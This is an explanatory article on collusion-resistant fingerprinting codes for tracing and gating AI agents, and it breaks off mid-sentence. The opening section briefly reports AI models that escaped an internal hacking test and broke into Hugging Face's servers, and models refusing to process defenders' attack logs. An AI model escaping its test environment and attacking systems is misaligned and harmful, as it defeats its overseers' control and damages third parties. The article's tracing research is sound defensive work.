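# Collusion-Resistant Markers for Tracing and Gating AI Agents

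## What a context marker is and why comparing copies threatens it

A context marker is a hidden signal placed in or around an AI agent. It lets whoever holds the matching secret identify the agent's context, which can be the account, session, licensed copy or environment it is running in.

An AI agent is a system that makes decisions and takes actions toward a complex goal with little human supervision. This is roughly the definition in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A vendor hosts a language model, and an operator builds an agent around it by adding tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, and a loop that keeps calling the model. The vendor logs every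 call under the operator's account and under a session, meaning one stretch of use. These logs don't show what the agent did with the model's answers. The people affected by the agent's actions can observe them, but can't see the account behind them.

An incident in July 2026 showed how wide that gap can be. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff recovered a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and that they had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability to look for the answers. The context was therefore a test environment, not a customer account. A marker in the traffic would have shortened the search only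 if Hugging Face had known whom to ask to read it.

### Tracing and gating

Tracing means using a marker after the fact to identify the context that an activity came from. In an everyday example from Chocron and colleagues, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with requests. That company has a record of the requests but can't link them to an account. If the requests carried a marker, the vendor could look up the account and tell its owner to fix the agent.

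Gating means using a marker to allow or block behaviour while the agent runs. A typical case is a security analyst who needs a model to read real attack code. Hugging Face had this problem during its own investigation, when commercial models refused to process the attack logs because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. That programme checks accounts openly, whereas a gating marker uses a hidden signal to turn a capability on in an approved setting and off elsewhere. Gating has to rely on the evidence available at that moment, while an investigator tracing an agent can wait for a long record to build up.

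### Five carriers

The carrier is whatever holds the marker. An agent has five possible carriers, which differ in who places the marker, who can read it, and what an attacker would have to obtain for a second copy.

| Carrier | Who places the marker | Who reads it | What a second copy would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | The vendor, as the model writes | The vendor, with a secret key | Text that the model wrote for another account |
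| Actions | Whoever controls how the agent picks its next step | Someone with the key and a log of the actions | A log of similar work under another identifier |
| Content the agent reads | An outside party who controls a page or message | The vendor, by searching its logs | The same page or message with a different signal in it |
| Model weights | The developer, before delivering each licensed copy | The developer, from the weights or from answers to secret inputs | Another licensee's file |
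| Access key | The issuer of the key | The issuer, once the key or something built from it turns up | Another customer's key |

A marker in text is meant to link a passage to the account that produced it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) explains why detecting that a machine wrote something is not enough. Its example is a bot that runs romance scams. The victims will not check for a watermark, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer moves to the next. If the text can be traced to the scammer's account, the vendor can cut off the scammer's access to the model.

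Actions can hold a marker because an agent often has several reasonable next steps. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identifier in the agent's choices of tool and subgoal, and recovers it even from incomplete logs. In its overview of the field, *LoRo-Mark* (2026) describes another method, which steers each user's agent toward its own subset of tool sequences that all do the same job.

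The signal travels the other way when it is in content that the agent reads. This signal is called a canary, and it is a distinctive item such as an invented reference code in a support message. In the attribution protocol of Chocron and colleagues, someone plants the canary where the agent will read it and the vendor searches its logs for that item, so tracing requires both parties.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was an early-access model from the French company Mistral, leaked by an employee of a business partner. If Mistral had marked each partner's copy differently, it could have identified the partner from the leaked file.

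Access keys are the oldest case. Pay-television companies can give each subscriber a different decryption key, so that they can trace a pirate decoder to the subscriber whose key it contains. An agent's key to a vendor's service already identifies an account in the vendor's records, without any hidden signal. But the account may not identify the user if people share or resell access. In a joint advisory about Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn of resellers that automatically obscure who the user is, and of premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers.

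The table uses "copy" more loosely in some rows than in others. An attacker with two licensed files of the same model can compare them number by number. Two accounts that ask a model different questions get different texts, which can't be compared position by position, though the account owners can still paste them together. How much of the theory of copying applies to a carrier depends a good deal on whether its copies can be lined up in this way.

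### Two meanings of "fingerprint"

Much of the literature calls these planted signals fingerprints, but it also uses that word for traits that nobody planted. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of browser agents running on 14 different models and trained a classifier to identify the model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a model's sessions it identified with how often it was right when it named that model, ranged from 45 percent for the hardest case to 96 percent for the easiest. Guessing would score about 7 percent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does something similar for whole agent products, running each one 30 times on the same browsing task to find its habits.

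Xu and colleagues trace how the confusion over the term "model fingerprinting" arose. It used to mean only reading a model's natural traits, but researchers began to apply it to signals that developers insert on purpose. The survey now separates "intrinsic" from "invasive" fingerprints. In the older field of media piracy, "fingerprint" has always meant a planted mark.

A natural trait belongs to a model, or to a model together with the software around it. When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed that software, the performance of a classifier trained on the old set-up fell to near chance. Two customers who run the same model in the same software start with the same habits, so the trait alone is not enough to tell their accounts apart. No one can redesign the trait to withstand an attack, either. By contrast, the issuer of a planted marker chooses which signal each customer gets, and can choose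 with attackers in mind.

### The film reviewers

Cohen and colleagues use a standard example from film distribution. A distributor sends a new film to several reviewers before its release and worries that one of them will leak it, so it prepares a slightly different version for each. The distributor assigns each reviewer a codeword, which is a string of symbols, and hides each symbol in one scene of that reviewer's version. If the film appears online, the distributor reads the symbols from the leaked version, scene by scene, and looks up whose codeword they spell.

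This works until reviewers cooperate. A coalition is a group of c attackers who pool their marked copies. A member working alone cannot locate the marks, but two members can find them by playing their copies side by side. The film is otherwise identical, so any difference must be a mark. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* traces the problem to this kind of comparison, which reveals where the fingerprint is in digital data and lets users alter it to hide their identities. The reviewers can then combine scenes from both copies into a version whose symbols match no reviewer's codeword.

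The distributor can now make two kinds of error. A false accusation names a reviewer who took no part, and a missed trace names nobody although a coalition produced the copy. The distributor could avoid either error alone by accusing no one or everyone, so a tracing rule is useful only if it keeps both rare. False accusations also increase with the number of innocent people. If a service has a hundred million accounts and its rule wrongly accuses any given innocent account once in a million traces, each trace would implicate about a hundred innocent customers.

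A trace succeeds if it identifies one member of the coalition. Cohen and colleagues point out that a trace cannot in general identify more, because the members can always leak a single copy unaltered, which contains no evidence of the others. Fingerprinting codes guarantee that the distributor will find one guilty party, provided that the coalition has at most c members and assembles the leaked copy only from scenes in their own copies.

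A single party can act as a coalition against an AI service by using many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they used to train their own models. One reseller ran over 20,000 such accounts at once. If each account's text had carried its own marker, one party would have held thousands of differently marked pieces. Spreading the traffic helped the laboratories escape bans, and they do not seem to have been thinking about markers. Still, their methods show that c could plausibly be in the thousands, far more than a handful of film critics. Even a correct trace would be of limited use against such a network because, as Anthropic says, a new account replaces each one it bans.

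### Why a serial number is not enough

The simplest codeword is a serial number. For example, the issuer could give each user a random 16-bit string, one of 65,536 possible, and trace a leaked copy by looking up its string in a list. This works against a lone leaker who leaves the mark intact. Cohen and colleagues also call a unique ID per user the obvious idea for marking text, if one ignores collusion.

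Now let two users combine their copies, with each of the 16 bits coming at random from one or the other. This is the mixture that *Collusion-resistant fingerprinting of parallel content channels* (2022) discusses under the name of interleaving. One possible outcome:

| | 16-bit string |
|---|---|
| User A | 0110 1001 1100 0101 |
| User B | 0011 1010 1101 0110 |
| Mixed copy | 0111 1011 1100 0111 |

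The mixed string agrees with A's in 13 places and with B's in 12, and it is neither of them. That is the normal result. At any one position, two random IDs have the same bit half the time, and then the mixed copy must agree with A. The other half of the time the IDs differ, and the mixed copy agrees with A only if the bit happened to come from A. The chance of agreement at one position is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the chance of agreement at all 16 is $(3/4)^{16}$, or about 1 percent. The same holds for B. The probability that the mixed copy matches neither user is about

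$$1 - 2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98.$$

The likely error depends on how many of the possible strings the issuer has given out. If it has given out all 65,536, every mixed string belongs to someone, and the lookup falsely accuses a third person 98 percent of the time. If there are only 1,000 users, the mixed string usually belongs to nobody, so the lookup fails to identify anyone about 96 or 97 percent of the time and accuses an innocent user about 1.5 percent of the time.

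Accusing the user whose string is closest to the mixed copy is unreliable. Each of the two culprits agrees with that copy in 12 of 16 places on average, against 8 for an innocent user. But an innocent user's string, set by 16 coin tosses, has a 3.8 percent chance of agreeing in 12 or more places, so among 1,000 users about 38 innocent people match the copy at least as well as a typical culprit.

Longer strings help a great deal. At 160 bits, each of two culprits agrees with the mixed copy in about 120 places and an outsider in about 80, and the chance that a given outsider reaches 120 is around one in ten billion. Larger coalitions undo this gain. When c users mix their copies at random, each agrees with the result at a fraction $1/2 + 1/(2c)$ of the positions, which for ten users is only 55 percent. At 160 bits that is 88 places against 80, and more than a tenth of all innocent users match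 that by chance. A coalition can also average its copies where the carrier allows it, and *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) found that averaging two copies of a sound recording can be enough to break traceability.

Each additional bit must be embedded in another scene, stretch of text, or decision by the agent. How many bits must each copy carry so that its issuer can identify a member of the coalition from a mixed copy while almost never accusing an outsider?

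## Codes designed to survive comparison: Boneh and Shaw, then Tardos

The answer depends on what a coalition can do to the marks. Boneh and Shaw assumed that a coalition can change a symbol only at positions where its copies differ. Later work on these codes has kept this premise, called the marking assumption. If reviewers in the group have different versions of a scene, they can choose which one to leak. If they all have the same version, they learn nothing about it by comparing copies, and its symbol goes into the leaked copy unchanged.

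This is a requirement on whoever hides the symbols. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, state it as two conditions. The mark must not affect the intended use of the data, and users must be unable to remove it without risking damage to parts the data needs to work. The theory of fingerprinting codes assumes both conditions hold and addresses how to choose the codewords and how to trace a mixed copy.

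The theory also treats a person who has several differently marked copies as several users, as in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011).

### What a coalition can build

The feasible set of a coalition C contains every string that its members could put into a leaked copy without breaking the marking assumption. For codewords of m bits,

$$F(C) = \{\, y \in \{0,1\}^m : y_i = b \text{ whenever every member of } C \text{ has } b \text{ at position } i \,\}.$$

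Suppose that three users have these six-bit codewords:

| User | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | 101100 |
| B | 110101 |
| C | 011100 |

A and B have the same bit at positions 1, 4 and 5, so those bits are fixed. They differ at positions 2, 3 and 6 and can write either bit at each. In the next table, x marks the positions where the coalition has a choice.

| Coalition | Strings it can build | Size of feasible set |
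|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1xx10x | 8 |
| A and C | xx1100 | 4 |
| B and C | x1x10x | 8 |
| A, B and C | xxx10x | 16 |

Each extra position where the members differ doubles the feasible set. Two users with random 160-bit strings differ at about 80 positions, so they can make around $2^{80}$ different copies. The issuer can't list them all in advance, so it needs a rule that works for any of them.

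Attackers might also blank a mark instead of swapping it. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues distinguish four versions of the attack in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*. In the weakest, the coalition can use only the symbols it has received at each position, and in the strongest it can write any symbol or an unreadable one. For codes with two symbols, all four are equivalent, because the issuer can treat an unreadable mark as a 0 (or as a 1). This equivalence holds only at positions where the copies differ. An attacker who can blank marks anywhere has broken the marking assumption, and codes that tolerate such erasures must be longer.

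### Why some error is unavoidable

Boneh and Shaw proved that no such code can trace without error once there are at least three users and two of them may collude. The proof uses the majority word, whose bit at each position is the one that at least two of the three users share. For A, B and C it is 111100.

Any two of the three users can build this string. At each position, at least two users have the majority bit, so every pair includes someone who has it. The pair must write that bit if both have it and may write it if only one does. In the example, 111100 is the only string in the feasible sets of all three pairs.

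Suppose that 111100 turns up in a leaked copy. Whichever of A, B and C the issuer accuses, the other two may have made the copy. If it accuses nobody, it misses the coalition. So no tracing rule is right in all cases. Longer codewords don't help, because any three strings have a majority word, and adding users doesn't help, because the argument needs only three. If each of the three pairs is equally likely to have made the copy, a rule that names one user is wrong a third of the time, and no other rule does better.

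One way around the proof is to use more than two symbols. Three users can then have three different symbols at one position, which leaves no majority. Blayer and Tassa note that a zero-error code needs more symbols than there are attackers. The attackers must also be unable to blank a mark. Otherwise, each pair could blank the positions where all three users differ, and the proof would still apply. Škorić and colleagues cite a zero-error code that uses $2c^2$ symbols for $c$ attackers. Ten attackers would require 200 versions of every scene, while practical systems usually manage no more than 16.

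### Boneh and Shaw's answer: a secret order

The proof shows that each pair can build the majority word, but to do so A and B would have to write C's bit at every position where their codewords differ, and they have never seen C's codeword. If C's bits look random to them, they have to guess. With three such positions they succeed one time in eight, and with 80 they practically never do.

Boneh and Shaw, who first presented their work in 1995 and published the journal version in 1998, therefore let the issuer keep some random choices secret and accept a small probability of error, ε. Their basic code is simple to write down. For four users it looks like this, with three bits in each block:

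| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The issuer then shuffles the nine positions into a secret order, the same for all four users. A real code has much longer blocks.

User 2 is the only one whose bits change between block 1 and block 2, so a coalition without user 2 can't tell those blocks apart. For example, user 1 has a 1 and user 3 has a 0 at all six positions in the two blocks. They can write any mixture of 1s and 0s, but because they can't sort the positions into blocks, the share of 1s will be about the same in both. A clear difference between blocks 1 and 2 in the leaked copy is therefore evidence against user 2, and a difference between blocks 2 and 3 is likewise evidence against user 3. The evidence against users 1 and 4 is more direct, since only user 1 could have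 supplied a 1 in block 1 and only user 4 could have supplied a 0 in block 3.

At least one member always leaves such evidence. If neither end of the code incriminates anyone, the first block is all 0s and the last is all 1s. The share of 1s must then rise from zero to one between them, and each clear rise points to a user.

The attackers can make that rise gradual. With n users, it may be only about 1/n from one block to the next, and distinguishing a step that small from chance requires on the order of $n^2 \log(n/\varepsilon)$ positions per block. There are n − 1 blocks, so the total length is of order $n^3 \log(n/\varepsilon)$, the figure Blayer and Tassa give. The code works against coalitions of any size, but for a million users $n^3$ is $10^{18}$, which makes the code far too long for a large service to use.

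Boneh and Shaw got around this by using the basic code only as an alphabet, within a scheme that Chor and colleagues had designed for pay-television decoders. Each user gets a random sequence of letters from an alphabet somewhat larger than c. The issuer writes out each letter in the basic code, which now has to distinguish only a few times c "users" instead of n. From each stretch of the leaked copy, the issuer recovers one letter that some member of the coalition had at that place. All these letters come from the c members, so at least one member matches at least 1/c of them. An innocent user matches only by chance, at about one place in 4c in the version of Chor and colleagues, which uses 4c letters.

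Blayer and Tassa give the length of the combined code as

$$m = O\!\left(c^4 \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\tfrac{n}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

or, for a fixed error rate, of order $c^4 \log n$. The number of users now matters very little, but doubling the size of the coalition makes the code sixteen times as long.

### Tardos's code: random bits with a secret bias

The basic code of Boneh and Shaw randomises only the order of the positions. Tardos, in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003; journal version 2008), made the bits themselves random, which cut the code length to order $c^2 \log(n/\varepsilon)$, roughly the square root of the length Boneh and Shaw needed. The construction has four steps, two before the copies go out and two after a leak.

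**Draw the biases.** For each position i, the issuer draws a secret number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the bias of that position. To do so it picks an angle r at random between 0 and 90 degrees and sets $p_i = \sin^2 r$. The resulting distribution is known as the arcsine distribution and has the density

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The distribution is more heavily weighted near 0 and 1. About 41 percent of biases fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent if every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely.

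The issuer keeps every bias between a small cut-off $t$ and $1 - t$. Tardos used $t = 1/(300c)$. Without the cut-off, the probability of accusing innocent users is generally high, according to *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011).

Each user's bit at position $i$ is set to 1 with probability $p_i$, independently of all other users and positions. Where the bias $p_i$ is 0.1, about one user in ten gets a 1. A user's codeword is their full row of bits.

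**Score every user.** Once a copy leaks, the issuer reads its string y and compares it with the codeword of each user. Let $X_{ji}$ be user j's bit at position i. The weight of that bit is

$$U_{ji} = \begin{cases} +\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i} & \text{if } X_{ji}=1,\\[2pt] -\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)} & \text{if } X_{ji}=0, \end{cases}$$

and the user's score $S_j$ is the sum of these weights over all positions where the leaked copy has a 1. If the bias is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a user who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and a user who has a 0 loses a third of a point. If the bias is 0.9, sharing the 1 is worth only a third of a point, since nine users in ten have it. At a bias of one in ten thousand, a single match would be worth about 100 points and could convict an innocent user almost by itself, which is why the issuer needs the cut-off.

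**Accuse those above a threshold.** The issuer names every user whose score exceeds a threshold Z. The code length is proportional to $c^2 k$ and the threshold to $ck$, where k is the natural logarithm of 1/ε, rounded up, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any given innocent user. (In the original paper the two constants are 100 and 20.)

The original score ignores every position where the leaked copy has a 0, although those positions contain just as much evidence. Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik later proposed a symmetric score that uses them all. Laarhoven (2019), in *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*, sets it out as follows:

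| Leaked copy | User's bit | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ |
| 1 | 0 | $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ |
| 0 | 0 | $+\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ |
| 0 | 1 | $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ |

The first two rows are Tardos's. In the other two, the same weights appear with their signs reversed.

### Scoring a few positions by hand

Suppose A and B collude and D is innocent. The table covers six positions, with biases chosen to give round numbers, and uses the symmetric score. A and B differ at positions 1, 3 and 5. They take A's bit at 1 and 5 and B's at 3.

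| Position | Bias | A | B | D | Leaked copy | A's score | B's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | | | **+5.83** | **+2** | **0** |

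A scores 5.83, including 5 points from positions 1 and 5, where only one user in ten and one in five, respectively, would have the leaked copy's bit. Innocent users' totals centre on zero, but D's total of exactly zero is a coincidence of these numbers. The original score, which skips positions 4 and 5, would give A 3.33, B 2 and D 0.

B is guilty and D is not, but their codewords differ by only one bit. Six positions are far too few to tell them apart, and Tardos's formula gives a code length in the thousands even for two attackers.

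Using the symmetric score is close to accusing the user whose string is nearest to the leaked one. As Laarhoven points out, the gap between a match and a mismatch at a position is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whichever bit the leaked copy has there. Ranking users by score is therefore the same as ranking them by a weighted count of their agreements with the leaked copy, with more weight on positions where the bias is extreme. A position with bias 0.01 counts about five times as much as one with bias 0.5. If every bias is 0.5, the method reduces to a plain count of matches. Laarhoven says this is the best choice against exactly two attackers, so a random serial number is a good code against a pair if it is long enough.

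### Why innocent scores centre on zero

Take a position with bias 0.1 where the leaked copy has a 1. An innocent user has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 3 points and a nine-in-ten chance of losing a third of a point. The gain and the loss cancel:

$$0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The weights cancel in this way at every bias, because

$$p\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}} - (1-p)\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)} - \sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.$$

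The coalition can't change this, because it has to choose what to write without seeing the innocent user's codeword, so its choices can't favour or avoid that user's bits. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) gives the same reason in its version of the proof: the attacker doesn't see the codeword, so there can't be too much correlation with it.

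The weights also have a variance of exactly 1 at every position that counts, so over m positions an innocent user's score typically strays from zero by no more than about $\sqrt{m}$. A service with millions of users has to worry about the few who stray much further. The standard bounds on such deviations assume that each term is small, and here a match on a rare bit can be worth dozens of points. Blayer and Tassa retrace how Tardos dealt with this. Multiply the score S by a small number α and take the exponential. Since $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2$ for x up to about 1.7, the zero mean and unit variance give

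$$E\!\left[e^{\alpha S}\right] \le e^{\alpha^2 m}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Pr[S > Z] \le e^{\alpha^2 m - \alpha Z}.$$

With Tardos's values, $\alpha = 1/(10c)$, $m = 100c^2k$ and $Z = 20ck$, the exponent is $k - 2k = -k$, so the probability of accusing a given innocent user is at most $e^{-k}$, which is no more than ε. The cut-off on the biases keeps $x$ below 1.7.

To protect all n users at once, the issuer divides ε by n. In an example from Blayer and Tassa, a service with a million users wants at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing any innocent user, so it sets the false-accusation rate for each user at one in a billion. Because the code's length depends on the logarithm of that rate, a hundred times as many users would make the code only about 22 percent longer.

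This half of the proof holds for a coalition of any size, even one much larger than the c that the issuer planned for. It also doesn't use the marking assumption, so innocent users are just as safe if the attackers find a way to alter marks that they should not have been able to detect. In both situations, the risk is that tracing may fail to identify any of the attackers.

### Why guilty scores must grow

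A single member of the coalition can keep a low score, as B did in the example, so the proof uses the coalition's combined score. This step does need the marking assumption.

Consider a position where x of the c members have a 1. If they write a 1 in the leaked copy, then under Tardos's original score their combined gain is

$$x\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}} - (c-x)\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}.$$

This may be positive or negative, depending on the bias p, which they don't know. What matters is its average over all the biases that could have produced the bits they see. The chance that a bias p gives this particular pattern of bits is $p^x(1-p)^{c-x}$. After substituting $p = \sin^2 r$, and leaving aside the small cut-off, the average contribution is

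$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\!\sin^{2x}\! r\,\cos^{2(c-x)}\! r\,\bigl(x\cot r-(c-x)\tan r\bigr)\,dr \;=\; \frac{1}{\pi}\Bigl[\sin^{2x}\! r\,\cos^{2(c-x)}\! r\Bigr]_0^{\pi/2}.$$

The integral is easy to evaluate because its integrand is, up to a factor of one half, the derivative of the expression in the brackets. If the coalition has both bits at the position, that expression is zero at both ends, so the average is zero. Writing a 0 also adds nothing, because the original score skips positions where the coalition writes a 0. So wherever the coalition has a choice, neither option lowers its expected total.

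That leaves the positions where all members have the same bit. If they all have a 1, they must write it under the marking assumption, and the bracket rises from 0 to 1, which contributes 1/π on average. If they all have a 0, they cannot write a 1, which would have reduced their total by the same amount. The expected combined score is therefore 1/π, or about 0.32 points per position, whatever strategy the coalition uses. The symmetric score also counts the positions where everyone has a 0, which doubles the figure to 2/π.

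Over m positions the coalition collects about m/π points, so at least one of its c members must have about m/(πc) or more, however the coalition spreads them. With Tardos's constants that is about 32ck, well above the threshold of 20ck.

The length of the code follows from the same comparison. The highest guilty score grows in proportion to m/c, while the spread of innocent scores grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so m has to grow as $c^2$ for the guilty score to exceed the innocent ones. The length also depends on the logarithm of n because the highest innocent score tends to rise with the number of innocent users.

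A coalition larger than the issuer planned for still collects about m/π points in total but divides them among more members. If 2c attackers share the points evenly, each scores about 16ck, which is below the threshold, so the issuer names nobody. An AI vendor that plans for ten colluding accounts and faces a thousand should expect to miss colluders, but not to accuse many innocent users.

The cancellation depends on the arcsine distribution. Suppose every bias were 0.5 and three users colluded. Under the symmetric score, a quarter of the positions would be forced and would each add 3 points to the group's total, but at every other position the colluders could choose the bit that took away 1 point. The total would then average zero, and the three would look innocent. Tardos drew many biases near 0 and 1 because even a large coalition often has only one version of the bit at such positions.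 Ten users all have a 0 about 90 percent of the time at a bias of 0.01, whereas at a bias of 0.5 they all agree at only one position in 512.

For a small coalition whose size the issuer knows, a short list of well-chosen biases is more efficient than the arcsine distribution. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, proved that these lists converge to the arcsine distribution as the coalition grows, so Tardos's choice is best for large coalitions under the symmetric score.

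### One culprit, by statistics, if the secrets hold

The guarantee is statistical. Its error probabilities come from the issuer's random draws, and the proof doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, so the guarantee holds even against a coalition with unlimited computing power. This applies only to the code; the method that hides each symbol in a film or a text may well depend on cryptography.

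The guarantee also covers only one member of the coalition. The proof shows that the coalition's points must put at least one member over the threshold, but a second may stay below it, and often does. An issuer that hands out content bit by bit can catch more members, because it can cut off each user it accuses and continue with the rest. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* proves that in such a setting every member eventually crosses the threshold. A vendor that serves an account every day is closer to that setting than a distributor that sends out a film once.

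Tardos's proof makes a missed trace much less likely than a false accusation. Its probability is below $\varepsilon^{c/4}$, where ε is the probability of accusing a given innocent user. Blayer and Tassa argue that missed traces should instead be the more likely error, because accusing an innocent user is much worse than letting a pirate go once, and pirates tend to repeat themselves. If the issuer misses three coalitions out of four, it still catches a repeat offender after four leaks on average. Allowing more missed traces also shortens the code. The argument suits an account that keeps misusing an agent, but not a licensed model file, where a single leak is enough to cause harm.

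The scheme depends on keeping both the biases and the codewords secret. Laarhoven calls it crucial that the coalition doesn't know the biases during the attack. Its members can estimate each bias from the share of 1s in their own copies, but the proof covers every strategy based on those copies. If the actual biases leaked, the coalition's choices would no longer cancel out, and it could keep its total score down. Innocent users would still be safe, because their scores average zero at each bias separately. But if their codewords leaked, attackers could frame them by making a copy that more closely matches those codewords. The issuer can do this at any time because it has all the codewords, so a trace is convincing only to people who trust the issuer.

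The issuer also has to store the biases for as long as it may want to trace a copy, and they take up a good deal of memory because they come from a continuous distribution. In *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues replace that distribution with a finite list of values and report that this can cut the extra memory to 1/32.

Tracing also takes time, because the basic method scores every user at every position. Laarhoven treats tracing as a search for the codewords nearest to the leaked string, a problem with known fast methods. Against two attackers, the number of codewords to examine grows as $n^{3/4}$, where $n$ is the number of accounts. For a hundred million accounts, that is about a million codewords, before overheads. The saving shrinks quickly as coalitions grow. With seven attackers, the exponent is 0.98, and the issuer must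 check most of its accounts.

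## How long the code must be, and which attack is worst

Tardos's code has a length of order $c^2\ln(n/\varepsilon)$, and no code can be much shorter. Tardos proved both facts in the same paper. For reasonable error rates, any code that traces coalitions of up to c among n users has a length of at least

$$m \ge K\,c^2 \ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

for some fixed number K. Here ε is the chance of accusing any innocent user at all, so each user's share of it is ε/n. Boneh and Shaw had proved only that the length must grow roughly in proportion to c. Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, raised this to $c^2$ for a restricted class of codes by working out what a coalition can achieve with weighted coin tosses, and Tardos then removed the restriction.

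The code length grows with the square of the coalition size $c$ for the same reason as in Tardos's scoring. A culprit's lead per position shrinks as $1/c$, while the effect of luck shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of positions. If the coalition doubles, the issuer needs four times as many positions. Tardos's lower bound means that no choice of codewords avoids this.

Adding users lengthens the code far less, because the length depends only on the logarithm of their number. For a service with a million users and ε = 0.001, doubling the number of users makes the code about 3 percent longer.

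### The constant in front

The bound leaves open the constant, which matters a great deal in practice. Tardos used 100. Blayer and Tassa replaced the numbers he had picked for convenience with parameters and searched for the best values, which lowered the constant to 85 for all coalition sizes. In better cases their code is about a quarter as long as Tardos's. Laarhoven and de Weger combined this analysis with the symmetric score and proved that 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more. Their constant falls as the coalition grows and approaches $\pi^2/2$, or about 4.93. They later proved that no choice of biases can bring this limit lower with the symmetric score. With other scores the limit is 2.

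The next table uses a million users, ε = 0.001 and ten attackers. Since $\ln(10^9)$ is about 20.7 and $c^2$ is 100, each constant is multiplied by about 2,072.

| Constant | What it applies to | Positions in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Tardos's original proof | 207,000 |
| 85 | Blayer and Tassa's analysis of the same code | 176,000 |
| 23.79 | Symmetric score, any coalition size | 49,300 |
| 4.93 | Symmetric score, limit for large coalitions | 10,200 |
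| 2 | Best possible code, limit for large coalitions | 4,100 |

The figures in the last two rows assume a large coalition, and ten attackers are too few for that. The gap between Laarhoven and de Weger's constant and 4.93 shrinks only as $c^{-1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a coalition a thousand times larger. An issuer who wants a proof that covers ten attackers should not plan on 10,200 positions.

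The figure of 4,100 also does not account for missed traces. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) gives a correction that raises the length to about 5,800 positions if the issuer accepts missing half of all coalitions, and to about 9,800 if it wants to miss only one in a hundred. Those figures assume that the issuer has tuned its scoring to the attack the coalition uses.

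For a thousand colluding accounts, even a constant of 2 means 41 million positions.

### Bits per position

The 2 comes from information theory. The fingerprinting capacity C is the largest number of bits about a culprit's identity that one position can supply while both kinds of error vanish as the code grows. Naming one user out of n takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the code needs at least $\log_2 n / C$ positions. Huang and Moulin (2010), in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*, proved that for large coalitions

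$$C \approx \frac{1}{2c^2\ln 2} \approx \frac{0.72}{c^2}.$$

Random bits show where this number comes from. If the coalition mixes its copies at random, one member's codeword agrees with the leaked string at a fraction $1/2 + 1/(2c)$ of the positions, so comparing the two is like listening to a line that garbles almost half of all bits. The line carries

$$1 - h\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2c}\right)$$

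bits per position, where $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For two attackers this is 0.189 bits, already close to the 0.180 that the large-coalition formula gives. For ten it is 0.0072.

Dividing $\log_2 n$ by the capacity gives

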